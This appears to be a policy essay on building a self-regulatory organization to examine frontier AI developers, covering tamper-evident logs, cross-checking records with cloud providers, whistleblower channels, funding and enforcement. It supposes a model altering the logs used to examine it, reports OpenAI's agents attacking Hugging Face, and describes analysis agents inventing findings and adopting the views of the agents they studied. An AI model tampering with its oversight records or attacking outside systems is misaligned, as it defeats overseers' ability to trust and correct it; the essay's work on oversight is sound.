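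An examiner of brokers has to worry only about dishonest people and faulty software, because a broker's order does not alter its own record. An examiner of AI developers also has to consider whether the model under examination could have changed the evidence.

Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for threats from staff and models. Such records would give an examiner one place to start. They would be more trustworthy if separate software wrote them and neither the models nor the researchers could alter them.

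A developer could also send the SRO a digital fingerprint of each day's log. This is a short code computed from the file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. If the developer later handed over an edited log, its fingerprint would not match the one the SRO had received. But this would not expose an entry that was false when the agent created it, or an activity that nobody logged. To catch either, the SRO would need a second record from someone else, as the Consolidated Audit Trail has when both the sender and the recipient of an order report it.

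### Records held by outsiders

Cloud providers could supply one such record. Suppose a developer's logs account for 90,000 chip-days in a month (one chip-day is one chip running for a day), but its cloud provider billed it for 100,000. The examiner would know to ask about the missing 10,000. Thomas's proposed levy on computing would help, because the SRO would have to collect figures on computing to charge for it. However, a bill does not show what the chips were doing. Google also runs its own data centers, so it would be supplying the records used to check its own logs.

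The targets of an attack also have records. Hugging Face defended itself against OpenAI's agents, according to a Fortune headline reproduced in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Hugging Face's evidence did not depend on OpenAI's logs. But outsiders can record only what reaches them, and a dangerous model that a company keeps inside its own network may leave them nothing to record.

Employees can see more. Anthropic promises to give at least 200 of them its complete risk reports, which would make it risky to put a false statement in one. It also promises an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy, and says it will not use contracts to stop employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Reports made through that channel go to Anthropic's executives and, in some cases, its board, so an SRO would need a separate one. Thomas suggests that each developer's safety officers form a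 joint committee with a direct line to the SRO's board.

Public surveys of companies are a weak substitute for this kind of access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades developers on safety, uses a 34-question survey. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing policies, and three concern internal use of models.

An examiner also has to look for risks that the company has overlooked. Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million conversations with its models without the usual filters against help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered the contractors' platforms. The company thinks the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models posed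 as of February from very low to low. It also said there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

METR's review of the February report covered a different section, so it could not have caught this. But a reviewer who checks only what a company wrote down will miss what it left out, as the NASD's examiner did when Madoff kept a bank account off his firm's books. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its own report. It learned of another incident on the same platforms in April 2026, after an outside tip.

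### Staff, tools and secrets

Three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and too little time to read them all, so they relied on AI agents for most of the analysis. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also produced about 5 percent of the activity under investigation. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which contained serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

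An SRO could use a model from a different developer, but that might expose one member's secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model running on the SRO's own computers would avoid this, though it might be less capable.

The computing cost looks manageable. Fifty investigations of this size, at $400,000 each, would cost $20 million a year, a tenth of the $200 million that the levy in Thomas's plan might raise. Skilled people are harder to find. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. Thomas would borrow developers' employees for the committees that draft technical rules, but would keep examiners on the SRO's permanent staff.

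The government has had trouble keeping a director at CAISI, its own testing center. Chris Fall resigned after about three months, according to Kahn, and the administration had replaced its original choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. An SRO could not easily exclude people who have worked for AI developers, because that would rule out many of the people qualified to examine them.

Examiners can also leak secrets by accident. METR (2026) disclosed two of its own security lapses. In March, an attacker stole a key to publicly available models from a researcher's poorly secured application and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. A developer had given METR the credits. Because METR often used the models heavily and did not pay for the credits, the unusual activity was harder to spot. In May, while other attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally left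 some sensitive data from AI models accessible to anyone who found a particular flaw. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it. METR has since hired a head of security.

An SRO would be much larger than METR and could afford better protection. But it would also hold secrets from every major developer, so one break-in could do more damage. Examiners who work at the developer's offices, as METR did at OpenAI, have to store less data elsewhere. They also depend more on the developer for data and equipment, so they would need a legal right to both.

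Some public scrutiny is possible even when developers keep information confidential. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a nearly complete risk report and publish their opinion of it, including whether they agree with what Anthropic removed from the public version. But Anthropic must arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the omitted information is important. An SRO could require an outside review of every risk report.

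### Six members

An AI SRO might begin with about six members, compared with FINRA's 3,184. If each body divided a $200 million budget equally among its members, the AI SRO would have about $33 million per member and FINRA about $63,000.

| | AI SRO with 6 members | FINRA with 3,184 members |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's share of the budget | 16.7% | 0.03% |
| Each member's annual payment | $33.3 million | About $63,000 |
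| Increase for each remaining member if one leaves | $6.7 million | About $20 |

FINRA's fees depend on a firm's size, so its largest members matter much more to it than this example suggests. Even so, an AI SRO would depend far more on each member. Thomas's levy on computing would reduce that dependence. Congress would set the levy's minimum and maximum rates, but a company could still press for the minimum.

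Six companies would have influence beyond money, because they would elect all the industry governors. An examiner who wanted to move to a frontier developer would also have to work for one of these six companies, all of them subject to examination. In the model by DeMarzo and his coauthors, an SRO that serves its members does just enough to keep the government from stepping in. Having fewer members makes it easier for them to agree on that minimum.

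Thomas expects competition to work in the opposite direction. Developers want the SRO to scrutinize their rivals, and because each rule burdens some companies more than others, at least one of them should always favor enforcing it. This is plausible where a developer can see the violation and gains from stopping it. For example, it could test a rival's released model and report that the safeguards were easy to get around. But it cannot see the models its rival uses internally. It may also hesitate to demand an intrusive inspection if it expects to be inspected next. Nasdaq's dealers policed one another very effectively, but they did so to keep spreads wide, and they could see every violation on a screen.

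An AI SRO would struggle to threaten expulsion credibly. FINRA membership is practically indispensable for most brokers, as the Cato Institute (2026) notes, but an expelled firm's customers can usually move to one of thousands of other firms. FINRA expelled four firms in 2024 without disrupting the market. If an AI SRO expelled one of six developers and this forced the developer to withdraw its models, businesses and government agencies that depended on them would have to switch quickly. The other five developers might not have enough computing power to serve them all.

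Suspending a single model is more believable, as the government's restrictions on Anthropic showed in June. Delaying a new release would do even less harm to existing customers and could be expensive for a developer whose rivals kept releasing models. But the developer could still use the delayed model internally, perhaps to build the next one. To prevent that, the SRO would also have to restrict internal use, and it would need access and logs to check compliance.

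Fines would have to be large to deter violations. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said some big brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully.

A regulator must also be willing to use its powers. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted," it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities disputes, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from criticism of brokers, but it is still striking that FINRA did not label even one firm.

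### Who should set the standards

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, and five individuals signed a letter to the leaders of the Senate. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they cite the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts as evidence that companies cannot be trusted to write the safety rules. They ask Congress to have the government set binding standards, to require independent audits, and to preserve stronger state laws.

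Thomas also wants compulsory rules and examinations, so he and the signatories disagree mainly about who should write the standards. He would let developers help draft them, so the supervising agency would need enough experts to recognize a weak proposal. The signatories' plan would require the government to have even more expertise, because officials would have to write the standards from scratch. Thomas doubts that Congress would let an agency pay for that expertise.

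Steele, a former assistant secretary for financial institutions at the Treasury according to his Roosevelt Institute profile, accepts a limited role for SROs if they supplement public oversight. His condition fits the securities cases better than a general objection to SROs does, because the NASD made its most demanding reforms only after the SEC and the Justice Department had investigated the market. But public oversight also failed in the Madoff case.

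Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, stresses that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. His position leaves room for industry involvement. *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, which he co-wrote for Brookings in 2024, calls for the government to oversee safety standards rather than dictate companies' practices. That approach is closer to Thomas's plan than to the September letter.

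Defenders of an SRO also argue that it could keep up with the technology. Frontier AI moves "on a different clock" from federal rulemaking, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Anthropic's four policy revisions in less than five months support the case for rules that can change quickly. But an SRO could change its rules quickly only if the agency that approves them also acted quickly.

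Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, as Hassabis proposed, but wants independent audits of compliance and a clear plan for making the rules compulsory. The Council on Foreign Relations piece is more open to the FINRA model and says its success depends on the details. It shares the concern about access, because a developer can currently decide, one release at a time, what evaluators may see.

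The same paper adds that an SRO could verify compliance well and still not be trusted. Allied governments may be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that the industry pays for. The public may not trust one that tests for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies but ignores people's concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality.
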